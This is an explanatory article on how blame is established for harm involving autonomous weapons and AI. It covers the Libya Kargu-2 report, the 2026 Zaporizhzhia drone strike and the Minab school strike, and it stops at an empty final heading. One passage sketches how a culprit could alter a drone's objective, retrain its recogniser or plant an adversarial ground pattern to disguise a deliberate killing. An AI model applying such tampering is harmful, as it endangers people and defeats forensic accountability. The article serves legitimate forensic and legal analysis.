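# Attribution Disputes and False Accusations in Incidents Involving Autonomous Systems

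## What it means to say that an autonomous system caused harm

Attribution means using evidence to establish which actor, system or decision caused an event. It becomes harder when the event involves an autonomous system, which is a machine or program that carries out part of its task without a person directing each step. This broad definition covers sea mines, attack drones, driver-assistance systems and AI agents that write and run code. When such a system is present at a killing, a crash or a computer break-in, accusers can also blame the system, and the accused can use it as an excuse.

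### Five questions in one accusation

"Their drone killed those people" looks like a single claim. Anyone who wants to check it has to answer five questions:

1. What object or software did the damage?
2. Who sent it or ran it?
3. Did a person or the machine make the decisive choice?
4. What caused that choice: data, design, an instruction, or interference from outside?
5. Who is answerable in law?

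In a hypothetical strike, a small drone explodes beside a queue of lorries at a border crossing and kills four drivers. The wreckage matches a model that a company in Country A sells. A militia launched the drone, using money and spare parts from Country B. The militia's operator drew a rectangle on a map and set the drone to attack missile launchers inside it. The drone's software mistook a lorry carrying long pipes for a launcher because the engineers had trained it on too few images of such civilian lorries. The militia's commander may be answerable, and perhaps Country B as well, depending on how closely its officers directed the attack. A minister who denounces "Country A's drone" would be right about where the drone came from but would be accusing a state that took no part in the attack.

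The fragments left by a strike on a lorry would look the same whether software chose the target or an operator saw the lorry on a screen and pressed a button to confirm. The dispute over the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed that investigators need to ask separately which model was used, who sent it, and whether a person or the software picked the target, because each question requires its own evidence. Wreckage usually identifies the model. Radar tracks, intercepted calls or a launch site may identify the sender. To learn who or what picked the target, an investigator generally needs the control logs or the software itself, which the accused tend to hold.

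Software without a body raises the same questions. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, describe Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get inside, but then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers.

The reason for a machine's choice is often the hardest thing to establish, because a culprit can prepare a misleading explanation in advance. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) gives a fictitious example. Someone buys a parcel drone, changes its objective so that it drops its load on a person, flies it, and then restores the original objective. An examiner who seizes the drone finds an ordinary delivery machine that seems to have had an accident. The culprit could also retrain the image recogniser to treat a particular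 person as a landing zone, or rewrite the code that triggers the drop. Without altering the drone at all, the culprit could place a sticker on the ground with a pattern computed to make the software mistake that spot for a delivery point.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or is in a position to stop it.

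*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Mines meet this definition, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves towards a target chosen by a person, and decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for people who decide. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator "on the loop", who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

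Pacholska (2022) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that existing weapons compare heat, sound, shape or trajectory with a library of patterns that people have defined. The machine "selects" a target when a sensor reading matches one of these patterns, and the words "choice" and "decision" mean no more than that when applied to software.

These labels describe how people set a system up, which may differ from how it operated during an incident. An operator with three seconds per alert may approve everything on the screen and still count as "in the loop". The opposite error is to assume that a weapon used its autonomous capabilities because it has them. According to a machine-generated UN transcript from September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on such weapons explained that the group's working characterization depends on what a system can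 do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon can meet that test in a laboratory, but this does not establish whether it selected the lorry at the border crossing.

### How blame goes wrong

A false accusation blames a party, person or machine that did not cause the harm, whether by mistake or on purpose. Analysts can name the wrong party in good faith when a weapon has changed hands several times. An attacker can also mislead them with a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's work.

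An accuser can also identify the right party but blame a machine for a human failure. For example, a commander who gave a reckless order may report a software fault, which spares everyone in the chain of command. People can also be blamed for a machine's failure. A company may blame the person assigned to monitor a system, even though the system failed faster than anyone could react. This benefits the manufacturer and whoever decided to buy the product.

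Other false accusations concern the evidence itself. Someone may call a genuine recording fake or present a fabricated one as real. Convincing fakes have made it easier for people to deny even what genuine recordings show them doing, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Whether the evidence is authentic doesn't settle whether the accusation is true. Someone may use a forged video to accuse a guilty man, or genuine footage of last year's strike to support a false story about this year's.

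### Who answers in law

Blaming an autonomous system may not relieve a state of responsibility. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers widely treat as customary international law, hold a state responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Article 8 adds the conduct of people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Country B's responsibility for the militia's conduct would depend on Article 8. Money and spare parts alone would not be enough, because the International Court of Justice requires effective control of the operation itself.

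Pacholska argues that these rules already cover autonomous weapons, and tests this on an imaginary army base. An automated gun guards the perimeter and flags people who carry weapons and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach with machetes and ignore the warning lights and loudspeakers. If the gun fires without human confirmation, the state is responsible. The wrongful conduct is the commander's decision to use such a weapon without verifying the target, and it is attributed to the state because the commander is an organ of the state. The commander's state of mind is in principle irrelevant.

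In the other version of the story, sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake, Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that no breach occurred, and without a breach no responsibility arises. Some scholars disagree because they read the ban on attacking civilians as objective, meaning that even an innocent mistake violates it. Pacholska finds modest support for the more lenient reading in a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a 2017 ruling of the High Court in London. Whoever is right, the responsibility gap comes from the law on mistakes and would exist even if the sentries had misjudged the villagers with no software involved.

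Some officer chose to field the machine, which is hard to reconcile with the view of a few writers that a state cannot be held responsible for a fully autonomous machine outside its direct control. The state's liability seldom depends on whether a person or the machine chose the target, but it can depend on why the target was chosen. Claiming a malfunction is therefore a more practical defence than denying control. Lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control, which excuses the resulting harm. An overlooked design flaw, however, can make the state responsible for a poor weapons review, so an accused government has a motive to report a broken part instead.

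Individual guilt depends far more on autonomy. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge for the war crime of attacking civilians. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, distinguishes soldiers by what they knew of the software they used. A soldier who knows the software will attack civilians, and intends it to, can be guilty, while a soldier with no reason to doubt the software is not culpable. The difficult case is a soldier who has some reason for doubt but uses it anyway, because recklessness falls short of intent. Lawyers call this the responsibility gap. Jain finds it both when soldiers deploy a weapon that picks its own targets and when they fire a weapon themselves on a program's advice.

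Judges can infer intent from circumstances. After a shell struck the Markale market in Sarajevo in February 1994, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly, because no military target was nearby. This inference is weaker when software chose the point of impact, since the software may have mistaken civilians for a military target without anyone intending to attack them.

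Whether a weapon is autonomous will also determine which rules apply to it, once states agree on some. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN expert group has spent years drafting provisions for lethal autonomous weapons alone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would oblige states to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. For the draft of mid-2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph requiring that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability matters most for attribution, because without it nobody can reconstruct why the drone picked the lorry. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus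 on 4 September 2026. The legal news service JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked treaty negotiations in November. The group received two more years to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be to support a finding. The same evidence can be enough for a commission of inquiry but not for a criminal court.

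| Standard | What the evidence must do | Who applies it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Give a careful person sound reason to think the claim true, even if other explanations remain open | UN commissions of inquiry; ICC judges deciding on an arrest warrant |
| Preponderance of evidence, or balance of probabilities | Make the claim more likely than not | Civil courts in common-law countries |
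| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim much more likely than not; no agreed figure | The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Rule out every reasonable alternative; often put at 90–95% | Criminal courts |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Jain cites research in which juries often convicted at a perceived probability of guilt between 50% and 75%, and describes an unresolved disagreement among ICC judges over whether to test each piece of evidence alone or weigh it all together. For cyberattacks, where technical attribution is never certain, Jain notes that some lawyers favour the preponderance standard when the accused is a state, but criminal courts cannot use that standard.

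### Weighing a trace

Probability theory has a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's confidence. The rule uses odds, where 3 to 1 means three chances in favour for every one against, or a probability of 75%.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect did it, divided by the probability of finding it if someone else did.

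Suppose investigators of a cyberattack start with even odds that a certain hacking group was behind it. They then find an unusual file-naming pattern that appears in 90% of the group's attacks and 5% of everyone else's. The pattern is 18 times as common in the group's attacks, so the odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%. If other attackers copy the pattern until it appears in 45% of their attacks, it is only twice as common in the group's, and the odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The probability then meets the civil standard of proof but no longer the usual figure for a criminal conviction, even though the group's behaviour has not changed.

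The starting odds also matter. If the investigators had at first given the group one chance in five (odds of 1 to 4), the uncopied trace would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The copied trace would raise them only to 1 to 2, and the culprit would more probably be someone else. Collecting more traces would not by itself solve this problem, because an imitator who copies one habit has probably copied the others. Two traces with a ratio of 18 each would have a combined ratio of 324 if they were independent, but the second trace adds much less if the same imitator could have copied both.

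The rule applies to machines too. Schneider and Breitinger propose comparing how likely a suspect AI system is to make the decisions seen in an incident with how likely other models are to make them. If an untampered copy of the drone's image recogniser would also have picked the lorry, the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1, and the strike gives no reason to suspect that anyone interfered with the software.

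## Whether a drone chose its own targets in Libya in 2020

In the spring of 2020, Libya's internationally recognised Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, pushed the forces of its rival Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The government's weapons included the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. A year later, a few lines about the Kargu-2 in a UN report became the standard example of a machine that had hunted people by itself. Most people who repeated the story claimed more than the UN's investigators had.

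### What the UN Panel wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, discussed the Kargu-2 in its report S/2021/229, in a section on how foreign weapons had changed the war. The Panel wrote that after the government began an offensive on 27 March 2020, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It gave the attacking weapons as combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as" the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

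The word "or" means that piloted drones, Kargu-2s or some other munition could have attacked the convoys, and the Panel did not match any of these weapons to a particular attack. "Remotely engaged" could describe a drone with or without a remote pilot. "Programmed" and "capability" describe what the weapon could do and leave open whether anyone used it that way.

The Panel also did not report in this passage that a Kargu-2 had killed or wounded anyone, and it gave no date or place for any single attack. The "significant casualties" mentioned in its next paragraph were Pantsir S-1 air defence systems, which Haftar's side lost to a mixture of drones and loitering munitions. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel gave exact death tolls, counting 30 cadets killed in an air strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020 and 17 civilians killed at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June. In the second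 case, it declined to identify the type or origin of the explosives because its imagery was too coarse.

The sources for the whole section, listed in a footnote, are confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own continuing analysis and social media commentary. The footnote lists no flight log or examination of recovered software, though the confidential sources may have known more than the Panel could publish.

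The Panel's job partly explains this. It had to find out who was breaking the embargo, so it only needed to show that a banned weapon had reached Libya, regardless of whether a person or the software picked the targets. The Panel also had little help, since Turkey did not give detailed answers to its enquiries about arms shipments.

### From the report to the headlines

The press noticed the passage in late May 2021. New Scientist reported that drones "may have" attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. Within days, the New York Post reported that a killer drone had hunted down a human target without being told to, and NPR described a military drone "with a mind of its own". These versions dropped the passage's "or", presenting one of several possible weapons as the one used, and treated the drone's ability to attack autonomously as if it had done so. Many readers also assumed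 that the attack had killed someone.

Specialists shortened the passage too. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at King's College London, left out every weapon except the Kargu-2 when summarising the UN's allegation in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), one of the more careful essays on how to check such claims.

The Panel made it easy to conclude that the drone chose its own targets, because it called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system without defining the term. Four years later, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) still found it unclear which technologies people mean by such terms, and argued that people fill the gap with imagination.

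Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but according to Kallenborn he acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button, and that its autonomy was mainly for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. STM had earlier marketed the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone with onboard machine learning.

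These statements don't contradict one another. A drone can recognise a person and still wait for a button press, and a customer or a later software version could remove that step. Both men had an interest in denying the charge, and neither backed the denial with records from the drones flown in Libya. But the accusers, who had the burden of proof, had no such records either.

### Testing for autonomy after the event

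Even an inspector with an intact Kargu-2 would have had trouble deciding between the two accounts because, as Kallenborn points out, "lethal autonomy" may be just a setting on a drone that a pilot normally flies. The usual methods of arms control are therefore poorly suited to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can look for the rows of centrifuges that enrich uranium, but making a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

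Kallenborn therefore proposes post-hoc verification, or checking after an event whether someone used a restricted weapon or function, instead of inspecting production. The essay draws on "Sherlock Drone", Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta's RUSI Journal article on what investigators can learn from captured drones. Some signs of such use can be seen from a distance during an attack, but others require the wreckage or information from inside the attacking army.

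People take about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple visual signal, and a video link adds delay. If a drone swerves towards a vehicle a twentieth of a second after the vehicle comes into view, no pilot ordered the swerve. To show this, an observer needs good sensor data on both the drone and whatever it was reacting to. Even a reaction this fast proves only that software controlled the movement, because a drone following a vehicle its pilot has already marked corrects its course just as quickly. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a pilot was in control, since an autonomous drone may also react slowly, and a designer who expected observers could add a delay.

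**Drones per operator.** One person can't steer hundreds of drones at once, so a very large attack suggests that software is helping to control the drones, but their number doesn't reveal how many pilots there were. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine released roughly 100 small drones from wooden containers near Russian airbases. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), although the attack looked like the work of a machine-controlled swarm. Pre-programmed routes are another ordinary explanation, since a thousand drones can each follow a list of satellite coordinates without selecting anything. Kallenborn considers it more telling if a large group changes its behaviour in response to events, which drones on fixed routes can't do, though a hidden team of pilots could.

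**Behaviour after the control link is lost.** A drone's behaviour under jamming can help show whether it chose its own target, a test that Kallenborn does not discuss. Many drones hover, land or fly home when they lose contact with the pilot. One that carries on and hits a moving target must have steered itself at the end, but the pilot may have chosen the target before the link failed. This kind of lock-on was the only use of machine vision that either side in Ukraine had adopted on a large scale by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The evidence that the drone chose the target is strong only if it strikes something that was out of its view when the link failed, and an investigator would need a recording of the radio traffic to establish when that happened. In Libya, the Panel described jamming by the Kargu-2's own side against Haftar's drones. That passage gives no evidence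 that the Kargu-2s had to operate without a link.

If a captured drone seems to have no radio receiver for commands, Kallenborn counts this as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. But it is strong evidence only that nobody steered the drone by radio after launch. A drone without a receiver may fly to coordinates that a person entered, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna and gives off no radio signal, so examiners also have to look for a cable spool or its mounting. Finding a receiver is even less conclusive, because a drone that can obey a pilot may have been flying in another mode. An operator can control a weapon like the Kargu-2, so this test could not have shown whether it chose its own targets.

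Finding an AI chip in a drone barely changes the odds between a drone that chose its own target and one that locked on to a target a pilot picked, because both would contain one. The same chip can also help a drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The absence of a chip is more informative, because a drone without a processor suited to image recognition probably could not have recognised targets by camera. Simpler sensors can still trigger a weapon without such a chip, as in a sea mine.

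A drone's recovered memory may contain its flight path, altitude, images and video, and its software shows which functions it had. A log that recorded the operating mode, the moment of target selection and any commands received could settle who or what chose the target. Armies have good reason to keep such data from an enemy. Kallenborn notes that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their memory or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack the reference copies of software that exist for many commercial models. Even an unaltered log can mislead, because it records sensor readings and an adversary may have spoofed the sensors.

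**Orders and doctrine.** Intercepted conversations about a plan to use autonomous mode would be valuable evidence of intent. Published policies, training manuals and official statements are weaker evidence, and Kallenborn treats them as context for judging whether a claim is plausible. They also depend on how open the state is. Demir's acknowledgement that Turkish platforms could field the technology is evidence of this weaker kind. It makes the UN's account more believable but doesn't show what happened to any particular convoy.

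A pre-programmed route can explain several of these signs at once, because a drone following one needs no receiver, sends no signals and keeps flying through jamming.

### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Six years after the fighting in Libya, Ukraine made a similar accusation against Russia, and this time investigators had hardware and readable code. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators on 24 August.

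According to Meduza's summary, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Ukrainians found that such drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robotics at a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that, according to the investigators, showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

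On this account, people and software shared the choice of target. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a certain petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

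The code makes this a much stronger case than the Libyan one. An examiner who can read which objects the drone was programmed to recognise does not have to infer its abilities from a sales brochure. The missing antenna and the radio silence are also consistent with autonomous targeting, although six drones are few enough for each to have had its own pilot, and a fixed route would account for the silence. The code cannot show whether the recognition software had identified anything before the crash. A drone navigating by terrain images towards a fixed point could have hit the same wall and killed the same people.

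It is also uncertain which drone's code the investigators read. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza reported that officials had described the module in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", and Tom's Hardware wrote of modules from the attack and from intact test drones. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters the remains of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. If the readable code came from another drone, the case depends on both having carried the same software, which is likely for a production model but less so for one still being tested.

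Ukraine is an interested party. It suffered the harm, holds the wreckage, and gains if the world sees Russia as the state that let autonomous weapons attack civilians. The findings may still be true, but someone else should check them, and the only outside check in the press accounts concerns the hardware. The Insider reported that The New York Times sent its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This identifies the computer but doesn't show what it did. Nvidia denied selling the part in Russia and said that it could not trace resold units.

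Earlier reports add less independent support than they seem to. On 1 July, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported that a Molniya had struck a target without a pilot. Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet, but its source for the Ukrainian claim was Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) reported the same day that Beskrestnov had published a photograph of a Molniya with no control antenna. These reports do show that Ukraine described such drones before the deaths, so it did not invent the type to explain them.

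*The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was actively testing autonomous targeting. By Kallenborn's reasoning, a chip is not conclusive, and the readable code is better proof. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reported that the AI company announced in September that it had disrupted a Russian group using its Claude model to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. This makes the Ukrainian account more plausible, but nobody has linked that group to the July strike.

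As in 2021, the headlines became more certain. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, stated autonomy as a fact. Tu.no's Norwegian headline, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), attributed the claim to Ukraine with the closing words "Ukraine believes". Politicians and officials soon joined in. Staples reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was "horrified" and called for an urgent ban. Days later, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was close to letting machines target human beings, although by Ukraine's own account this drone was looking for propane tanks.

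Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, and each qualification is needed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, dates what was probably the first autonomous killing of any kind to about two years earlier, when ten Ukrainian drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, volunteered that AI had identified the targets. STM had denied this of its own drone, perhaps because a UN body had just linked the drone to an embargo breach. A manufacturer's claim is weak evidence either way, since the company may be advertising its product or trying to avoid sanctions.

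Castellanos-Jankiewicz also holds that once a drone is flying jammed and out of contact, no one can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. That may well be true of most drones, but it is too pessimistic for those that fail to explode and carry unencrypted memory, as some of the Molniyas did.

Of the five questions that an accusation like this contains, the Libyan case leaves more open:

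| Question | Libya, 2020 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the damage? | Unanswered for any single attack; the Panel listed several kinds of weapon | A Molniya drone, according to Ukraine |
| Who sent it? | The government's side, with Turkish support; the Panel did not name the Kargu-2's operators | Russian forces, according to Ukraine |
| Did a person or the machine make the decisive choice? | Unanswered | People chose the petrol station; whether the software had chosen a tank before the crash is unanswered |
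| What caused that choice? | Unanswered | Training to recognise propane tanks, if the code came from this drone; why it hit the building is unanswered |
| Who is answerable in law? | Unanswered for the attacks; the Panel's findings concerned the embargo | Russia, if its forces launched the drone; the guilt of any individual is unanswered |

Ukraine could narrow the gaps in its own evidence by giving an outside laboratory a complete copy of the module's memory, with documents showing which aircraft the module came from. The laboratory could then run the recogniser on pictures of the approach to the petrol station and see whether it picks out a tank, and at what distance. This would show what the software was likely to do, but only a log from the flight could show what it had done by the time the drone reached the wall.

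## Who or what was to blame for the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. President Donald Trump blamed Iran, but US investigators soon concluded that the missiles were probably American. Meanwhile, many people blamed artificial intelligence, particularly Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of the US military's targeting software.

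A Tomahawk cruise missile steers itself to a target that people have set, and the Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir, is decision-support software, so neither is an autonomous weapon.

### Whose missiles they were

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, reconstructed the morning's events from survivors' accounts and Iranian media. The school had begun sending pupils home because war had broken out, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them. A teacher in the yard said the first impact came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Staff had taken some children to a prayer room for safety, and a missile hit that too. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

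The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

Trump said that the missile was probably Iranian. Satellite pictures of the school and the base beside it showed much more damage than a single hit by a stray missile could explain. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* counted at least six other damaged buildings in the compound. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (4 March 2026) concluded that the school was probably hit in a precision strike on the base, perhaps because of outdated target information.

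On 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. Weapons specialists at the Open Source Munitions Portal, which Airwars helps to run, also identified Tomahawk parts in photographs from the school.

The video and the photographs came from Iran, which gives some reason to doubt them, and the video shows a strike on the base rather than on the school. Mehr, the Iranian news agency that released the video, later published what Airwars took to be AI-generated portraits of some of the dead children. Bellingcat checked the video by matching its buildings to a real place, a method that doesn't depend on trusting the agency. Iran also could not have arranged the damage in a commercial satellite company's pictures.

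The most persuasive evidence of US responsibility came from the American side. Reuters reported on 5 March that US military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. According to that report, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave the same finding, citing two US officials. These reports are not fully independent, since they all rely on unnamed people who knew of the same inquiry. But the inquiry could presumably consult the military's launch records, and officials had little reason to invent a finding against their own side.

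American officials conceded less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, told a House committee on 19 May that staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated" with a US strike. He did not accept responsibility, and in the same answer he said the school was on "an active IRGC base". Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Trump's remarks sound more like a description of an American error than of an Iranian one.

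The evidence did not support Trump's accusation against Iran, but it is less clear what he knew when he made it. A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but that doesn't show what anyone had told the president.

### How many people died

Iranian officials counted dozens of dead within hours and 149 dead pupils by the next day. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, so early counts may have included some people twice or listed survivors as dead. On 9 April Ebrahim Taheri, Minab's prosecutor, lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, consisting of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. One of the pupils, Makan Nasiri, was still missing after DNA tests. Iran had no obvious propaganda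 reason to lower the toll, which makes the correction more credible.

Airwars counts names from a government list in its minimum toll only if independent sources also report them. Its October assessment gives a minimum of 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children.

| Source | Date in 2026 | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 4 March | About 165 |
| The Intercept | 11 March | At least 175 |
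| UN human rights experts, in a United Nations transcript | March | At least 175 |
| Iranian authorities | Before 9 April | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 156 or 157, depending on the press account |
| Airwars | 8 October | 157 to 168 |

The UN mission's figure is uncertain because news reports of it differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives it as 157. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives at least 178 for Minab and another strike together, and 22 for the other strike alone, which leaves 156 for Minab. The difference does not affect any question of blame. The figure of 175 came from the first weeks and is probably too high.

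### What the UN mission concluded

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. CENTCOM denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

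According to AP, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out both a missile that missed the base and damage that spread from a hit next door. It does not mean that anyone intended to kill children, because an officer who believed the building belonged to the navy would have aimed at the same point. The mission held that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military objective.

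Public information strongly supports the point about verification. Reuters found dozens of photographs of pupils on the school's website and a listing for the school in a local business directory. Satellite images showed its coloured walls as early as 2018, and playground markings in the months before the strike. Someone who looked at a recent image or searched for the school's name would have had good reason to stop.

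"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), a recording of the mission's presentation, its chair Sara Hossain listed the evidence for the whole report, most of which concerned Iran's repression of protesters. The mission had interviewed 73 witnesses, studied satellite imagery, video and photographs, and examined 75 documents from the Iranian government. It had no access to the country, so Iran controlled part of the evidence. However, the mission was hardly on Iran's side, since the same report accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity.

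The mission also lacked the American records. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The White House and the State Department dismissed the findings by attacking the Human Rights Council, and the statements AP quoted contained no other account of how the school came to be hit.

The finding against the United States is the same whether or not AI was involved, but a case against an individual officer might depend on what the software had shown them.

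### How a building becomes a target

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described the usual process after interviewing former military officials. Together with the account in The New York Times, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. Intelligence analysts record what a foreign building is for. The DIA supplied this information for Minab.
2. CENTCOM puts the site on a target list that the United States has built up over decades. Military lawyers review the list, and would remove a building that they knew to be a school. Fixed sites such as the Minab base are "deliberate targets", chosen in advance.
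3. Maven combines satellite imagery, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and propose munitions. Claude's part is to scan and summarise documents for it.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people look at the target again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures.
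5. People approve the strike, and a crew launches the missile.

This describes common practice, and the former officials could not say whether anyone had asked for the image comparison in Minab.

Most of the checks in the process can depend on the first step, although they appear independent. If the database describes a school as a naval building, a lawyer has no reason to remove it from the target list, and Maven may present it as a valid target. A reviewer who looks only at a current photograph sees a building beside a base, as the record would lead them to expect. Only a check against another source, such as an older image or the school's website, is likely to expose the error.

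Speed makes such a check less likely. According to The Decoder, Maven with Claude embedded in it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many people were working at once, and analysts had studied some of the sites for years, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

### From blaming Claude to blaming people

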